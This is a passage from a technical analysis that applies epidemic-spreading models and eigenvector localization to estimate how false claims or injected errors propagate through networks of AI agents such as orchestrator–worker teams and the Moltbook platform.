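Martin and colleagues attribute the hub's large entry to feedback, in which the hub raises its neighbours' entries and they in turn raise the hub's. Among AI agents, this would mean an orchestrator that drops a false claim and adopts it again when its workers repeat it. But the recovery probabilities that Xie and colleagues fitted were at most 0.025, so an orchestrator would rarely drop the claim. The linear update still counts each return of the error to the hub as growth, even though an agent that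 already has the error can't catch it again.

Martin and colleagues proposed the non-backtracking matrix, which removes these echoes by counting only routes that don't immediately turn back. Its largest eigenvalue is 0 for a star and m − 2 for a group of m agents who all read each other. Three reviewers who all read each other would therefore outweigh a star with any number of workers. The matrix suits errors that each agent catches at most once. But Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2020) found in *The localization of non-backtracking centrality in networks and its physical consequences* that its leading eigenvector is also localized on small parts of many real networks.

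### One very strong link

Two agents can hold most of the squared weight without being hubs. If they influence each other with strength w and have no other links, the pair's leading eigenvalue is w and each agent has half of the squared weight. In a larger network, the leading eigenvector can concentrate on such a pair if w is greater than the leading eigenvalue of the rest of the network.

Goltsev and colleagues tested the effect of link strength in a network of 40,421 physicists linked by joint papers. With equal link strengths, the leading eigenvector's IPR was 0.0081, or about 123 effective nodes. With measured strengths, it was 0.34, or about three effective nodes, and the eigenvector was concentrated on two physicists with 37 and 28 links. The link between them had a strength of 34.3, compared with an average of 0.51 across all links.

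The link of strength 34.3 explains only part of the result. The formula for two hubs joined by a strong link predicts an eigenvalue of about 34.5 and an IPR of 0.49, but the measured eigenvalue was 47.6. The link can contribute at most 34.3 to the eigenvalue, so more than a quarter of the measured value must come from other links.

The round-by-round model limits how strong the link between two agents can be, even for a writer and a checker who exchange drafts many times. The chance that the error crosses a link in one round is βa_ij, which can't exceed 1. If ordinary links have strength 1, no link can be stronger than 1/β. The lowest β that Xie and colleagues fitted was 0.37, which allows a link at most 2.7 times as strong as an ordinary one. A pair would need a link more than ten times as strong to outweigh an orchestrator with 100 workers, and this is possible only if β is below 0.1. Strong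 links could therefore concentrate the eigenvector on two agents mainly in systems where most messages have little effect.

### The survey of 38 real networks

Pastor-Satorras and Castellano's 2018 survey covers 38 real networks, including collaborations, roads, emails and protein interactions. It leaves out networks whose best-connected node (the hub) belongs to the densest core, because it is then hard to tell whether the eigenvector is concentrated around the hub or in the core. The table counts the eigenvector as concentrated in the core, or in the hub and its neighbours, if that group has at least 30% of the squared weight. Any cutoff from 12% to 30% gives the same counts.

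| Where the eigenvector sits | Networks | Rule names the right group |
|---|---|---|
| Hub and its neighbours | 11 | 6 |
| Densest core | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 4 | – |
| Neither | 8 | – |

This rule predicts that the eigenvector concentrates on the star if √q_max is larger than the mean number of links inside the core, and on the core if √q_max is smaller. The prediction is wrong for ten of the 26 networks in which the eigenvector concentrates on only one group. The rule is therefore much better at estimating the eigenvalue than at identifying the agents on which the eigenvector concentrates.

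Pastor-Satorras and Castellano explain most of the rule's failures by comparing how far each group's estimated eigenvalue falls below the whole network's. The rule is unreliable when one shortfall is between about 0.4 and 2 times the other, and all ten errors are in or very near this range. It works well in the clearest cases, such as a network of 5,835 physicists that included 19 people who were all linked to each other. Those 19 had an eigenvalue of 18, compared with 18.04 for the whole network, and 99.7% of the leading eigenvector's squared weight.

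But the rule can fail even when the two estimates differ clearly. In an Amazon network of 262,111 nodes, the star's eigenvalue is 20.5, the core's is 6.6 and the whole network's is 23.6. Under the rule, the eigenvector should concentrate on the star, yet the star has only 0.2% of the squared weight and the core has even less. The four networks in the "both" row are easier to explain, because many of the hub's neighbours also belong to the core.

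Even when the eigenvector sits on the hub and its neighbours, the hub itself may have little weight. In nine of the eleven networks in the first row, the largest eigenvalue is at least 1.4 times √q_max, so links among the neighbours or to other nodes must matter too. A short calculation limits the hub's share. The hub's entry h, multiplied by λ, is the sum of its q neighbours' entries. Their squares sum to at most 1 − h², so the entries sum to at most √(q(1 − h²)). It follows that

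h² ≤ q/(λ² + q)

For a pure star, λ² = q and the hub's share of the eigenvector's squared weight is limited to one half. The physicists' network with equal link strengths has a hub with 278 links and a largest eigenvalue of 51.3. The hub and its neighbours have 69% of the squared weight, but the hub itself can have at most 10%, so guarding only the hub would leave most of the weight on unguarded nodes.

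These 38 networks aren't a random sample, and none of them consists of AI agents, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often an agent network's leading eigenvector will be localized on a hub. They do give an operator a reason to compute the eigenvector instead of inferring where it is localized from the two estimates. The calculation takes very little time for a network of a few thousand agents.

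### Common layouts of agent systems

The next table applies the rule to six ways of arranging 100 agents. All links have strength 1 in both directions, and the values are calculated.

| Layout | Largest eigenvalue | Estimate from the rule | Effective number, 1/IPR | Where the squared weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator, 99 workers | 9.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | Half on the orchestrator |
| Two orchestrators sharing 98 workers | 14 | 9.9 | 7.8 | A quarter on each orchestrator |
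| Ten orchestrators linked to each other, nine workers each | 9.9 | 9 | 12 | 92% on the orchestrators |
| A layer of 10 linked to every agent in a layer of 90 | 30 | 18 | 36 | Half on each layer |
| Two-way chain | 2.0 | 2.0 | 67 | Spread around the middle |
| All linked (mesh) | 99 | 99 | 100 | Equal on all agents |

The star and the ten linked teams have almost the same largest eigenvalue, and so almost the same threshold, but judging by their eigenvectors, one agent needs guarding in the star and ten in the linked teams. Linking the orchestrators makes them a core, which shifts weight to them from the workers. The ninety workers together have 8% of the weight, whereas the workers in the star have half.

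The rule underestimates the largest eigenvalue of layered systems. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras had predicted this failure. In a network with two layers of p and r agents, where each agent links to every agent in the other layer and none in its own, the largest eigenvalue is √(pr), which comes from the whole network rather than any smaller part. The two researchers thought such cases unlikely in networks that grow without a plan, but engineers plan agent systems and may well choose layers. In this two-layer network, each layer has half of the leading eigenvector's squared weight, whatever its size, so the agents in the smaller layer have the largest entries.

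A chain has no hub or dense core, and its leading eigenvector is extended. For a chain of n agents, the effective number of agents is 2(n + 1)/3, which grows linearly with n. This calculation assumes that links run both ways, so it doesn't apply to most pipelines of agents, which pass work in one direction only.

### Measured networks of agents

Companies that run teams of agents don't seem to publish how many links each agent has. The best measurements from 2026 are of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in late January. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million comments and drew a link from each commenter to the author of the post. The resulting network had 39,924 agents. Half had received comments from no more than six others, and the most popular from 1,031.

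The densest core had 343 agents, or 0.9% of the network, each linked to at least 102 others in the core. If links count equally in both directions, the core's largest eigenvalue is at least 102. The star around the agent with 1,031 commenters has a largest eigenvalue of √1,031 ≈ 32. A hub would need links to more than 10,404 agents, about a quarter of all those on the platform, for its star's eigenvalue to exceed 102.

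A few agents may have gained that many links by writing comments rather than receiving them. One agent posted more than 120,000 comments, but Sodano and colleagues don't report how many different agents it replied to. Their removal experiment suggests that such commenters were at the centers of large stars. Removing the 1% of agents who had commented on the most others shrank the largest connected group to 75% of its original size, while removing the 1% who had received comments from the most others left it at 98%. Many agents must have been connected to the rest of the platform only through a few prolific commenters.

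The distribution of links on Moltbook doesn't show whether the leading eigenvector is concentrated on the core or on the hubs. Sodano and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of about 1.5 to the number of commenters per agent, but a pure power law fitted the data poorly. The exponent is also outside the range of the proof by Chung and colleagues, which covers only exponents above 2, so the fact that it is below 2.5 is only weak evidence for the core. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, examined an earlier version of the network with 17,417 agents and found that well-connected agents were linked mainly to poorly connected ones, which is typical of stars. Moltbook thus has both a dense core and hubs with many otherwise isolated neighbours, and finding out where the eigenvector is concentrated would require the full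 matrix.

That matrix would be far from symmetric. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports that only about 20% of links ran in both directions during the platform's first three and a half days. In the larger network that Sodano and colleagues studied, only a third of the agents belonged to the largest group whose members could all reach one another by following links in the direction of the comments. The star's √q and the core's mean number of links both assume two-way influence, so on this platform they identify candidate structures but not where the eigenvector is concentrated.

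## Whether a concentrated eigenvector means few affected agents

An orchestrator with a hundred workers has the same leading eigenvector whatever β and δ are, but the expected number of affected agents can be two, fifty or nearly all 101, depending on how far β/δ is above the threshold. So the second premise, that a concentrated eigenvector means few affected agents, holds at best within a limited range of β/δ. Outside that range, the number depends more on whether agents ever drop an error and whether they can pick it up again.

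### Errors that agents can pick up again

The round-by-round model is a version of what epidemiologists call the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible). An agent that drops the error becomes susceptible again and can pick it up any number of times. Most of the literature lets time run continuously and treats β and δ as rates, so that only their ratio affects the long-run outcome. It usually writes this ratio as λ, but λ already stands for an eigenvalue here, so let r = β/δ. If the unit of time is the average time an agent takes to recover, the probability s_i that agent i carries the error changes at the rate

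ds_i/dt = −s_i + r(1 − s_i) Σ_j a_ij s_j

The first term represents recovery and the second represents new adoption. The equation is the quenched mean-field approximation, which keeps the links fixed while the error spreads ("quenched") and treats the agents' states as independent ("mean-field"). An exact equation would have to track how often pairs, triples and larger groups carry the error together. Van Mieghem (2014), in *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound*, considers it highly unlikely that anyone will solve the exact equations for any network.

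Even without independence, the chance that at least one of several agents passes the error on is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the linear update can overestimate the spread but not underestimate it. Therefore, if r is below 1/ρ(A), the expected number of affected agents shrinks to zero. Müller and Metz likewise describe 1/ρ(A) as a rigorous lower bound on the true threshold. Above this value, the mean-field equation predicts a lasting cascade, but the true process may still die out.

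### The number affected just above the threshold

Goltsev and colleagues derived the expected number of affected agents for networks in which influence is equal in both directions. In a steady state the rate of change is zero, so

s_i = r(1 − s_i) Σ_j a_ij s_j

Just above the threshold, the probabilities are small and nearly proportional to the leading eigenvector. Write s_i = c f_i, where f is the eigenvector, scaled as before, and c is an unknown size. Since Af = λf, the sum on the right is cλf_i. The equation can't hold exactly for every agent, because the true pattern differs slightly from f. Multiplying both sides by f_i and adding up over all agents removes the main effect of that difference, which leaves

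c = rλc − rλc² Σf_i³

Let τ = rλ − 1 be the relative distance above the threshold, so that τ = 0.1 means 10% above it. For small τ, the solution is c ≈ τ/Σf_i³, and the expected number of affected agents is

**Σs_i ≈ τ Σf_i / Σf_i³**

If m agents have equal entries in the eigenvector and all other entries are zero, the number of affected agents is mτ. For a star with q workers, the entries sum to (1 + √q)/√2 and their cubes sum to (1 + 1/√q)/(2√2), so the number is 2√q·τ.

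For a star with a hundred workers, the formula predicts 20τ affected agents. If the same 101 agents all read each other, it predicts 101τ. When each network is 10% above its own threshold, that is about two affected agents in the star and ten in the fully linked network. Localization does go with fewer affected agents here. But the star's predicted number grows as workers are added, reaching 100τ with 2,500 workers, while the effective number 1/IPR stays at about four.

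The difference between the two counts can be much larger. In Goltsev and colleagues' simulated power-law network, the effective number is about five, but the measured coefficient gives 170τ affected nodes, or 17 at 10% above the threshold. An isolated star as large as the one around the network's main hub would give only 36τ. Most of the difference comes from the many nodes two or more steps from the hub, which have tiny entries in the eigenvector.

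Goltsev and colleagues also solved the steady-state equation for two networks of physicists with measured link strengths. The coefficient was about 30 for the astrophysicists' network, whose eigenvector they classed as extended, and about 6 for the network in which two physicists hold most of the squared weight. At 10% above the threshold, the second network would have 0.6 affected people on average. Much of the time, nobody would be affected, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting cascade.

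### An orchestrator with a hundred workers

For a star, the mean-field steady state has an exact solution, which Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, give. Let h be the probability that the orchestrator carries the error and w the probability for each worker. The two equations are

h = r(1 − h)qw and w = r(1 − w)h

and their solution above the threshold is

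h = (r²q − 1)/(r²q + r), w = (r²q − 1)/(rq(1 + r))

The table gives the calculated values for q = 100, where the threshold is r = 0.1.

| β/δ | Orchestrator | Each worker | Expected number affected | Near-threshold estimate, 20τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 16% | 1.7% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 52% | 7.2% | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 71% | 12.5% | 13 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 32% | 33 | 80 |
| 1 | 98% | 49.5% | 50 | 180 |
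| 15 | 99.9% | 94% | 95 | 2,980 |

The influence matrix, its eigenvector and its IPR are identical in every row, but the probabilities follow the eigenvector less closely as r increases. At the threshold the orchestrator is ten times as likely as a worker to carry the error, as in the eigenvector, but at r = 1 it is only twice as likely. The orchestrator's probability can't exceed 100%, so once it is nearly certain to carry the error, further increases in r raise only the workers' probabilities. The last row is close to the lowest ratio that the values fitted to AI agents allow.

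The example also works with round-by-round equations in place of the continuous one. *Virus Dynamics on Starlike Graphs* (2011) proves that the round-by-round equations for a star have the same threshold, β/δ = 1/√q, and that it is necessary and sufficient. For the last row, these equations also give about 95 affected agents when β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025.

Far fewer agents are affected if each agent divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, as in the contact process, which *An overview of epidemic models with phase transitions to absorbing states* (Mata, 2020) reviews alongside SIS. The threshold is then r = 1. For the star with a hundred workers, the mean-field equations give 2.2 affected agents at twice the threshold, compared with 13 in the table. At r = 15, they give 14, compared with 95. The eigenvector is also much more concentrated, with 99% of its squared weight on the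 orchestrator.

In this version of the model, the premise is nearly right. This version would suit an orchestrator that can brief only one worker at a time. If an orchestrator instead copies a false claim into every worker's instructions, it probably persuades each worker as easily as it would persuade a single one, so the table is the better guide.

### How far above the threshold the error stays local

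In a star, an error has no surrounding network to spread into. A larger network has both the localized pattern and extended patterns, which cover many more agents. Each pattern starts to grow when r exceeds 1 divided by its eigenvalue, so localized spread is plausible only until r reaches the threshold of the first extended pattern.

In Goltsev and colleagues' simulated network, the eigenvalue with the localized eigenvector was 18.47, and the largest eigenvalue with an extended eigenvector was about 15.3. The corresponding thresholds for r are 0.054 and 0.065. An error should therefore stay near the hubs only until r is about 21% above the first threshold. By their formula, the second-largest hub becomes active when r is about 13% above it. The transition at the second threshold is gradual, and they conclude that a network like this has no strict epidemic threshold.

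The band can be much wider if the rest of the network is sparse. *Epidemic Threshold of Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Complex Networks* (Lee, Shim and Noh, 2012) considers a hub from which long two-way chains extend. With 100 chains of 1,000 agents, the localized pattern has an eigenvalue of about 10, so its threshold is about 0.1. A long chain has an eigenvalue of only 2, so the chains can't sustain the error by themselves until r = 0.5, and the band extends to five times the first threshold. At r = 0.4, the mean-field equation gives about 54 affected agents out of 100,001, and longer chains would hardly change this number. At r = 1, each agent far from the hub has a 50% chance of carrying the error, so about 50,000 agents are affected.

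An operator would therefore need at least the two largest eigenvalues. In the earlier example of an orchestrator with 100 workers and ten reviewers, these are 10.09 and 8.96, so the reviewers can keep the error going among themselves once r is 13% above the first threshold. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a related tool, a set of thresholds for the separate communities in a network, and compares these with the global threshold. The largest eigenvalue of a community taken by itself can't exceed that of the whole network, so the community's threshold is never lower than the global one.

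Even the first threshold does not always depend on the leading eigenvector. In Müller and Metz's model of networks with one-way links, described earlier, the leading eigenvalue stopped determining the threshold once the standard deviation of the infection rates exceeded half the recovery rate. Above the threshold, the infection probabilities were spread over many nodes in all the cases they studied, although they became very uneven close to the threshold.

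The width of the band may hardly matter for AI agents, because the fitted ratios are far above even the long chain's threshold of 0.5.

### The dispute over hubs

The mean-field equation ignores chance. In a real team, all the affected agents may happen to drop the error before anyone passes it on again, and then it can't return. In the first row of the star's table, if the agents were independent, the chance that nobody carries the error at any given moment would be 15%, which is too high for that state to last.

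Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2019), in *Cumulative Merging Percolation and the epidemic transition of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model*, estimate that an error in an isolated star lasts for about exp(r²q/a) recovery times, where a is either 1 or 4 (which one is still unsettled in theory). For a hundred workers, this is between one and four recovery times at r = 0.11 and at least 500 at r = 0.5. The steady state with two affected agents is therefore largely an artefact of the approximation, but the one with 33 may well outlast the task.

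Mata notes that the infection eventually dies out in every finite network, even above the threshold. A finite network's threshold can therefore only separate short lifetimes from very long ones. In their 2010 paper, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras place the threshold between lifetimes that grow logarithmically with the network's size and lifetimes that grow exponentially with some power of that size.

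Physicists disagreed for most of a decade about how far an infection spreads in very large networks with many hubs when r is between the localized and extended thresholds. In 2010, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras argued that the largest hub and its neighbours keep the infection alive and spread it to a fixed share of the whole network. On this view, the infection is not contained even when the eigenvector is localized. Goltsev and colleagues replied that the infection stays near the hubs until r reaches the extended threshold.

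Lee and colleagues thought that the infection would not last even around the hubs. If V nodes each carry the infection with probability s, all of them recover at once after a time of roughly (1 − s)^(−V), which is very long for a large hub but still finite. The infection therefore dies out around one hub after another, starting with the smaller ones, and the total declines extremely slowly. Physicists call this a Griffiths phase. Lee and colleagues observed the slow decline in simulations of a network whose hubs are far apart, where lasting infection began only at r of about 0.65. They expected a different result when hubs are directly linked, because one hub can then reinfect another.

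Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013), in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, argued that hubs can reinfect each other without a direct link. In their approximation, one hub infects another at a distance of d steps at the rate r × (r/(1 + r))^(d−1). If r = 0.2, each additional step cuts the rate to a sixth, and a hub four steps away catches the infection about once every 1,080 recovery times. But a hub stays active for a time that grows exponentially with its number of links, while in many networks the distance between nodes grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the hubs gain links quickly enough as the network grows, they eventually stay active long enough to reinfect each other, and the threshold falls to zero. The network that Lee and colleagues simulated has much longer distances, which explains its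 finite threshold.

Lee and colleagues disagreed in their *Comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold for the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Dynamics"* (2013). They calculated that long-distance reinfection could sustain infection only in nodes with more links than a value proportional to the logarithm of the network's size. Such nodes and their neighbours make up a share of the network that approaches zero as the network grows. Lee and colleagues also objected that Boguñá and colleagues had counted every node that was ever infected, instead of those infected at the same time.

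Mathematical proofs support Boguñá and colleagues on the main question. Mata reports that Chatterjee and Durrett proved a zero threshold for infinitely large random networks with power-law exponents above 3, and that Mountford and colleagues extended the result to exponents between 2 and 3. A localized eigenvector therefore doesn't confine the infection to the hubs in these networks, however small r is.

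The 2019 paper by Castellano and Pastor-Satorras explains why simulations had seemed to disagree with the proofs. It treats each hub that can sustain the infection as a cluster whose range increases with its number of links. Two clusters merge if each is within the other's range, and the merged cluster has a longer range than either had. The infection lasts if a cluster forms that contains a fixed share of the network. The resulting threshold lies between the localized and extended ones. It falls to zero as the network grows, but more slowly than 1/ρ(A). With a power-law exponent of 3.5, a hundredfold increase in the largest hub's links lowers 1/ρ(A) tenfold but the predicted threshold only about 4.6-fold. The predicted threshold agreed well with earlier simulations of up to 100 million nodes. The behaviour described in the proofs would appear only in networks with far more than a billion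 nodes.

A weaker version of Goltsev's band therefore remains. Between 1/ρ(A) and the true threshold, the infection should linger around separate hubs and slowly disappear. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras had not confirmed this numerically. Doing so is difficult because both ends of the band approach zero as the network grows.

Ferreira, da Costa and colleagues (2016), in *Metastable localization of diseases in complex networks*, isolated the effect of a single hub. They simulated networks of up to a billion nodes in which every node had six links except for one hub, which had 100 in one version. The mean-field equation predicts localized spread from r = 0.097 and general spread from 0.167. In the simulations, general spread began at 0.203. Below this value, temporary outbreaks occurred around the hub, with no sharp onset. The hub was important well below 0.203, but its effect disappeared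 as r approached that value, and the outbreaks looked the same as in a network without a hub. This happened because activity elsewhere in the network had become long-lived too, and there was far more room for it there.

Much of this dispute concerns limits that no team of agents will reach. A team with one orchestrator has no distant hub that could reinfect it, so the error either dies out by chance or spreads through the star as in the table. Teams with several orchestrators are closer to the disputed case. *The effects of individual versus community-influenced isolation on SIS epidemic persistence* (2025) studies a variant of SIS with isolation on a network whose centre is linked to m hubs, each with m leaves of its own. An orchestrator that supervises other orchestrators has the same layout. When the centre recovers, any hub that is still infected can reinfect it. For large m, the infection's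 survival time grows exponentially with a power of m, at any positive infection rate.

### If agents never drop the error

If δ = 0, an affected agent stays affected. This is the SI model, which *The Behavior of Epidemics under Bounded Susceptibility* (2015) contrasts with SIS. It has no threshold. The error eventually reaches every agent that a chain of links connects to the seed, which is the whole team if every agent can reach every other. The entries of the eigenvector do not affect the final number of affected agents.

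This case is probably closer to current AI agents than the steady state of the SIS model. The fitted recovery probabilities are at most 0.025 per round, so an agent keeps an error for at least 40 rounds on average, and many tasks will end sooner. In those tasks, the number of affected agents depends mainly on how many the error can reach before the task ends.

Over a short task, an error can even reach more agents in a network with a localized eigenvector than in one with an extended eigenvector. Suppose that β = 0.37, the lowest fitted value, and that no agent recovers. In a star with an orchestrator at the center and 100 workers around it, an error that starts at the orchestrator misses a given worker in all of ten rounds with probability 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. After ten rounds it has reached about 100 of the 101 agents. If the same agents form a two-way chain and the error starts in the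 middle, it can advance by at most one agent per round in each direction, with probability 0.37, so it reaches an average of 8.4 agents in ten rounds. The error therefore reaches about twelve times as many agents in the star, which has the localized eigenvector, as in the chain.

This happens because every worker is at most two steps from every other. A localized eigenvector often indicates a hub, which shortens the routes between agents.

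### If no agent can pick up the error twice

Some agents may drop an error and then reject it for good, perhaps because the correction stays in their context. Epidemiologists call this the SIR model, with R for "recovered". Castellano and Pastor-Satorras pointed out in 2010 that a hub is much less important in this model, since its neighbours can't reinfect it. In their simulations of networks with a power-law exponent of 4.5, the formula 1/ρ(A) predicted thresholds between 0.057 and 0.112, depending on network size. The results fitted a threshold of about 0.31 much better, and this value did not fall as the networks grew.

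The non-backtracking matrix, used above to exclude such echoes around hubs, replaces A in this case. It has a row and a column for each direction of each link. An entry is 1 if one link leads into the other without going straight back to the agent it came from, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the chance that an affected agent passes the error to a given reader before dropping it. Karrer, Newman and Zdeborová (2014) showed in *Percolation on sparse networks* that, in a large network without short loops, the error can reach a fixed share of the agents only if p exceeds 1 divided by this matrix's leading eigenvalue. In other networks the formula gives only a bound. *Percolation and localisation* (2025) interprets the eigenvalue as an average branching factor, roughly the number of new links that each link leads to.

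For a star, this eigenvalue is zero because every route that doesn't turn back ends after at most two links, so the localized mode disappears. Martin and colleagues saw the same effect in networks that contained more than a star. In their synthetic examples, the ordinary eigenvector was localized where theory predicted it would be, but the non-backtracking version never was.

An error can affect many agents despite the missing mode. If it starts at the orchestrator, it reaches an average of 1 + pq agents, including the orchestrator. If it starts at a worker, the average is 1 + p + p²(q − 1). With q = 100 workers and p = 0.5, these averages are 51 and about 26 agents. The error can spread this far without a chain reaction because the orchestrator communicates with every worker.

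These totals count every agent that ever carried the error, while the SIS table counts those that carry it at one moment. At r = 0.11, the chance p is about 0.1, so an error at the orchestrator reaches about 11 agents in total, compared with the table's 1.9 at any one moment. If an injected instruction makes an agent delete a file or send a message, the total is the relevant number, since dropping the instruction later doesn't undo the action.

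An operator can't choose between the two matrices by looking at the network. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras showed in *Relevance of backtracking paths in epidemic spreading on networks* (2018) that the non-backtracking formula gives a qualitatively wrong threshold for large networks if nodes can catch the infection again. When they barred a node from directly reinfecting the one that had infected it, the behaviour changed completely. Agents that resist an error only for a while fall between the two cases. Mata notes that mean-field theory treats such temporary immunity as equivalent to SIS, although the actual spread can differ when some nodes have far more links than others. Whether an agent that has rejected a false claim will later accept it from the same colleague depends on the AI model it runs on and on what stays in its context, and the influence matrix includes neither.

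## One-way communication: where a failure starts and where it ends up

Most of the formulas so far assume that influence is equally strong in both directions. But an orchestrator may write its workers' entire instructions and use only a line or two of each reply. The source eigenvector shows where an error is most dangerous if it starts there, and the spread eigenvector shows where the error ends up. When influence is unequal, the two can be concentrated on different agents, and the third premise fails.

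### Two eigenvectors for one mode

The spread eigenvector r is the right eigenvector, for which Ar = λr. An agent's entry in r depends on the entries of the agents it reads. The source eigenvector ℓ has the same eigenvalue, but an agent's entry in ℓ depends on the agents that read it. The sum of those readers' entries, each weighted by the strength of its link, equals λ times the agent's own entry.

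To see what ℓ is good for, multiply each agent's probability of carrying the error by its entry in ℓ and add up the results. Write this total as ℓ·s(t). The linear update multiplies it by exactly g = 1 − δ + βλ in every round, wherever the error started. After many rounds the probabilities are proportional to r, and only one multiple of r gives the right total:

**s(t) ≈ gᵗ × (ℓ·s(0) / ℓ·r) × r**

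The spread eigenvector r gives the shape of the pattern, and the seed affects only the pattern's size, through the entries of the source eigenvector ℓ. *A measure of individual role in collective dynamics* (Klemm, Serrano and colleagues, 2010) derives the continuous-time version of this result exactly at the threshold, where g is 1. It also explains that an agent has a large entry in ℓ if many long routes start from it. By the same reasoning, an agent has a large entry in r if many long routes end at it.

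By the formula, when influence is one-way, a seed excites the leading mode in proportion to its entry in the source eigenvector only. The rule from Xie and colleagues mentioned earlier, which refers to the seed's entry in the eigenvector, needs this correction.

Klemm and colleagues tested the source eigenvector on simulated epidemics in which nobody catches the disease twice. At the threshold, they started a million outbreaks from each member of a karate club of 34 people. The ranking of members by average outbreak size correlated at 0.97 with the ranking by eigenvector entry and at 0.86 with the ranking by number of links. Friendships in the club run both ways, so this test can't distinguish the eigenvector for where an outbreak starts from the one for where it ends up. But the source eigenvector also predicted outbreak size well near the threshold in the network of a roundworm's neurons,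 where links run one way. Counting links worked better far above or below the threshold, and the ratios β/δ fitted to AI agents are far above it.

### An orchestrator that broadcasts

Suppose that an orchestrator influences each of 100 workers with strength 1, and each worker influences the orchestrator with strength 0.0025. Let the orchestrator's entry in the spread eigenvector be h and each worker's be w. The two equations are

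λw = h and λh = 100 × 0.0025 × w = 0.25w

so λ² = 0.25 and λ = 0.5. Each worker's entry is twice the orchestrator's. For the source eigenvector the link strengths change places. The orchestrator's entry satisfies λh = 100w, which makes it 200 times each worker's.

The next table gives the shares of squared weight. Its last row is for a symmetric version of the matrix, in which both directions of each link have the average strength, about 0.501.

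| Eigenvector | Orchestrator | Each worker | IPR | Effective number, 1/IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 99.75% | 0.0025% | 0.995 | 1.0 |
| Spread | 0.25% | 1.0% | 0.010 | 100 |
| Symmetric version | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25 | 4.0 |

The source eigenvector is about as localized as an eigenvector can be, because the orchestrator is the only agent where a failure is dangerous if it starts there. The spread eigenvector is extended, because the failure then affects the workers. An operator who used only the source eigenvector to forecast the damage would expect one affected agent. With only the spread eigenvector, the operator would see no reason to treat the orchestrator differently from any other agent.

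With β = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, an error at the orchestrator reaches about 40 workers in the first round. An error at a worker lasts ten rounds on average and has a 0.1% chance per round of reaching the orchestrator, so it gets there in only about 1% of cases. When it does, it spreads as widely as an error that started there.

If the orchestrator influences each worker with strength d and each worker influences it with strength u, the orchestrator has d/(u + d) of the squared weight in the source eigenvector and u/(u + d) in the spread eigenvector. These shares don't depend on the number of workers, and they are equal only if u = d.

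### What a symmetric matrix hides

Many network tools accept only two-way links, but averaging the two directions to use them distorts the results. In the example, averaging produces an ordinary star, with half of the squared weight on the orchestrator. It also raises the largest eigenvalue from 0.5 to about 5, which lowers the apparent threshold from β/δ = 2 to 0.2.

Averaging assumes that dangerous seeds and likely victims are the same agents. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Locating influential nodes via dynamics-sensitive centrality*, point out that in a network with two-way links, the most influential nodes are also the most likely to be infected. They warn that their argument for this isn't rigorous, since it allows probabilities above 1.

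Real one-way networks differ widely in how far the two groups overlap. Rodgers, Tiňo and Johnson (2023), in *Influence and Influenceability*, multiplied the two eigenvectors entry by entry and added up the products, which gives 1 if the eigenvectors are identical and 0 if they share no nodes. The sum was 0.003 for the food web of a Scottish estuary, 0.278 for a roundworm's neurons, 0.831 for flight routes between US airports and 0.904 for a random network. For the broadcasting orchestrator, it is 0.10. Rodgers and colleagues attribute the differences to hierarchy. Energy in a food web moves from plants to predators and rarely back, whereas a busy airport both sends and receives many flights.

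They also simulated several processes, including one in which each node adopts the majority opinion among the nodes that influence it. The nodes at the start of the hierarchy influenced the outcome most, and how easily they could sway the whole network depended on how strict the hierarchy was. Teams of agents with an orchestrator, workers and a final writer resemble the food web more than the airports, unless the later agents send work back.

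### Chains and other systems with no way back

If the workers send no replies at all, the orchestrator still influences every worker, but every route ends after one step, so every entry of A² is 0. If Av = λv for a nonzero vector v, then λ²v = A²v = 0, so every eigenvalue is 0.

When ρ(A) is 0, the growth condition βρ(A) > δ can't hold for any values of β and δ. Xie and colleagues use this inequality as their main check when the fitted δ is close to zero. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) similarly treats a spectral radius above 1 as the sign that false claims will grow as agents pass them on. If there are no loops between agents, that spectral radius is just the largest weight that any agent gives to its own earlier state, however strongly the agents influence each other.

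But the workers still receive the error. In an earlier calculation with β = 0.37 and no recovery, an error at the orchestrator of a two-way star reached about 100 of the 101 agents in ten rounds. That calculation did not use the workers' replies, so the result is the same for a one-way star, even though the spectral radius is 10 for the two-way star and 0 for the one-way star.

A one-way chain of twelve agents, in which each agent reads only the one before it, is an even clearer counterexample. Every eigenvalue is again 0. The only spread eigenvector has all its weight on the last agent, and the source eigenvector has all its weight on the first. Both have an IPR of 1, the highest possible value, yet an error at the first agent must pass through all the agents in between to reach the last. If each handover passes the error on with probability 0.92, the highest β that Xie and colleagues fitted,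 it affects 7.9 of the twelve agents on average and reaches the last one 40% of the time.

A zero eigenvalue means that the error can't sustain itself. Once the first agent has dropped it, no other agent can pass it back, and the error disappears from the chain one agent after another. But AI agents seem to drop errors so rarely that a short task will probably end before this happens.

### Errors that grow before they fade

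An error can also grow at first in a system that has loops but is below its threshold. Suppose β = 0.4 and δ = 0.3 in the earlier example of the orchestrator that hears weak replies. The ratio is 1.33, below the threshold of 2, and the leading growth factor is 0.9, so based on the eigenvalue, errors should shrink by 10% a round. But if the error starts at the orchestrator, the linear model gives 41 expected affected agents after one round and a peak of 61 after three, and the number takes 44 rounds to fall below 1. The linear model counts some workers twice, and correcting for this gives a peak of about 45 agents after two rounds.

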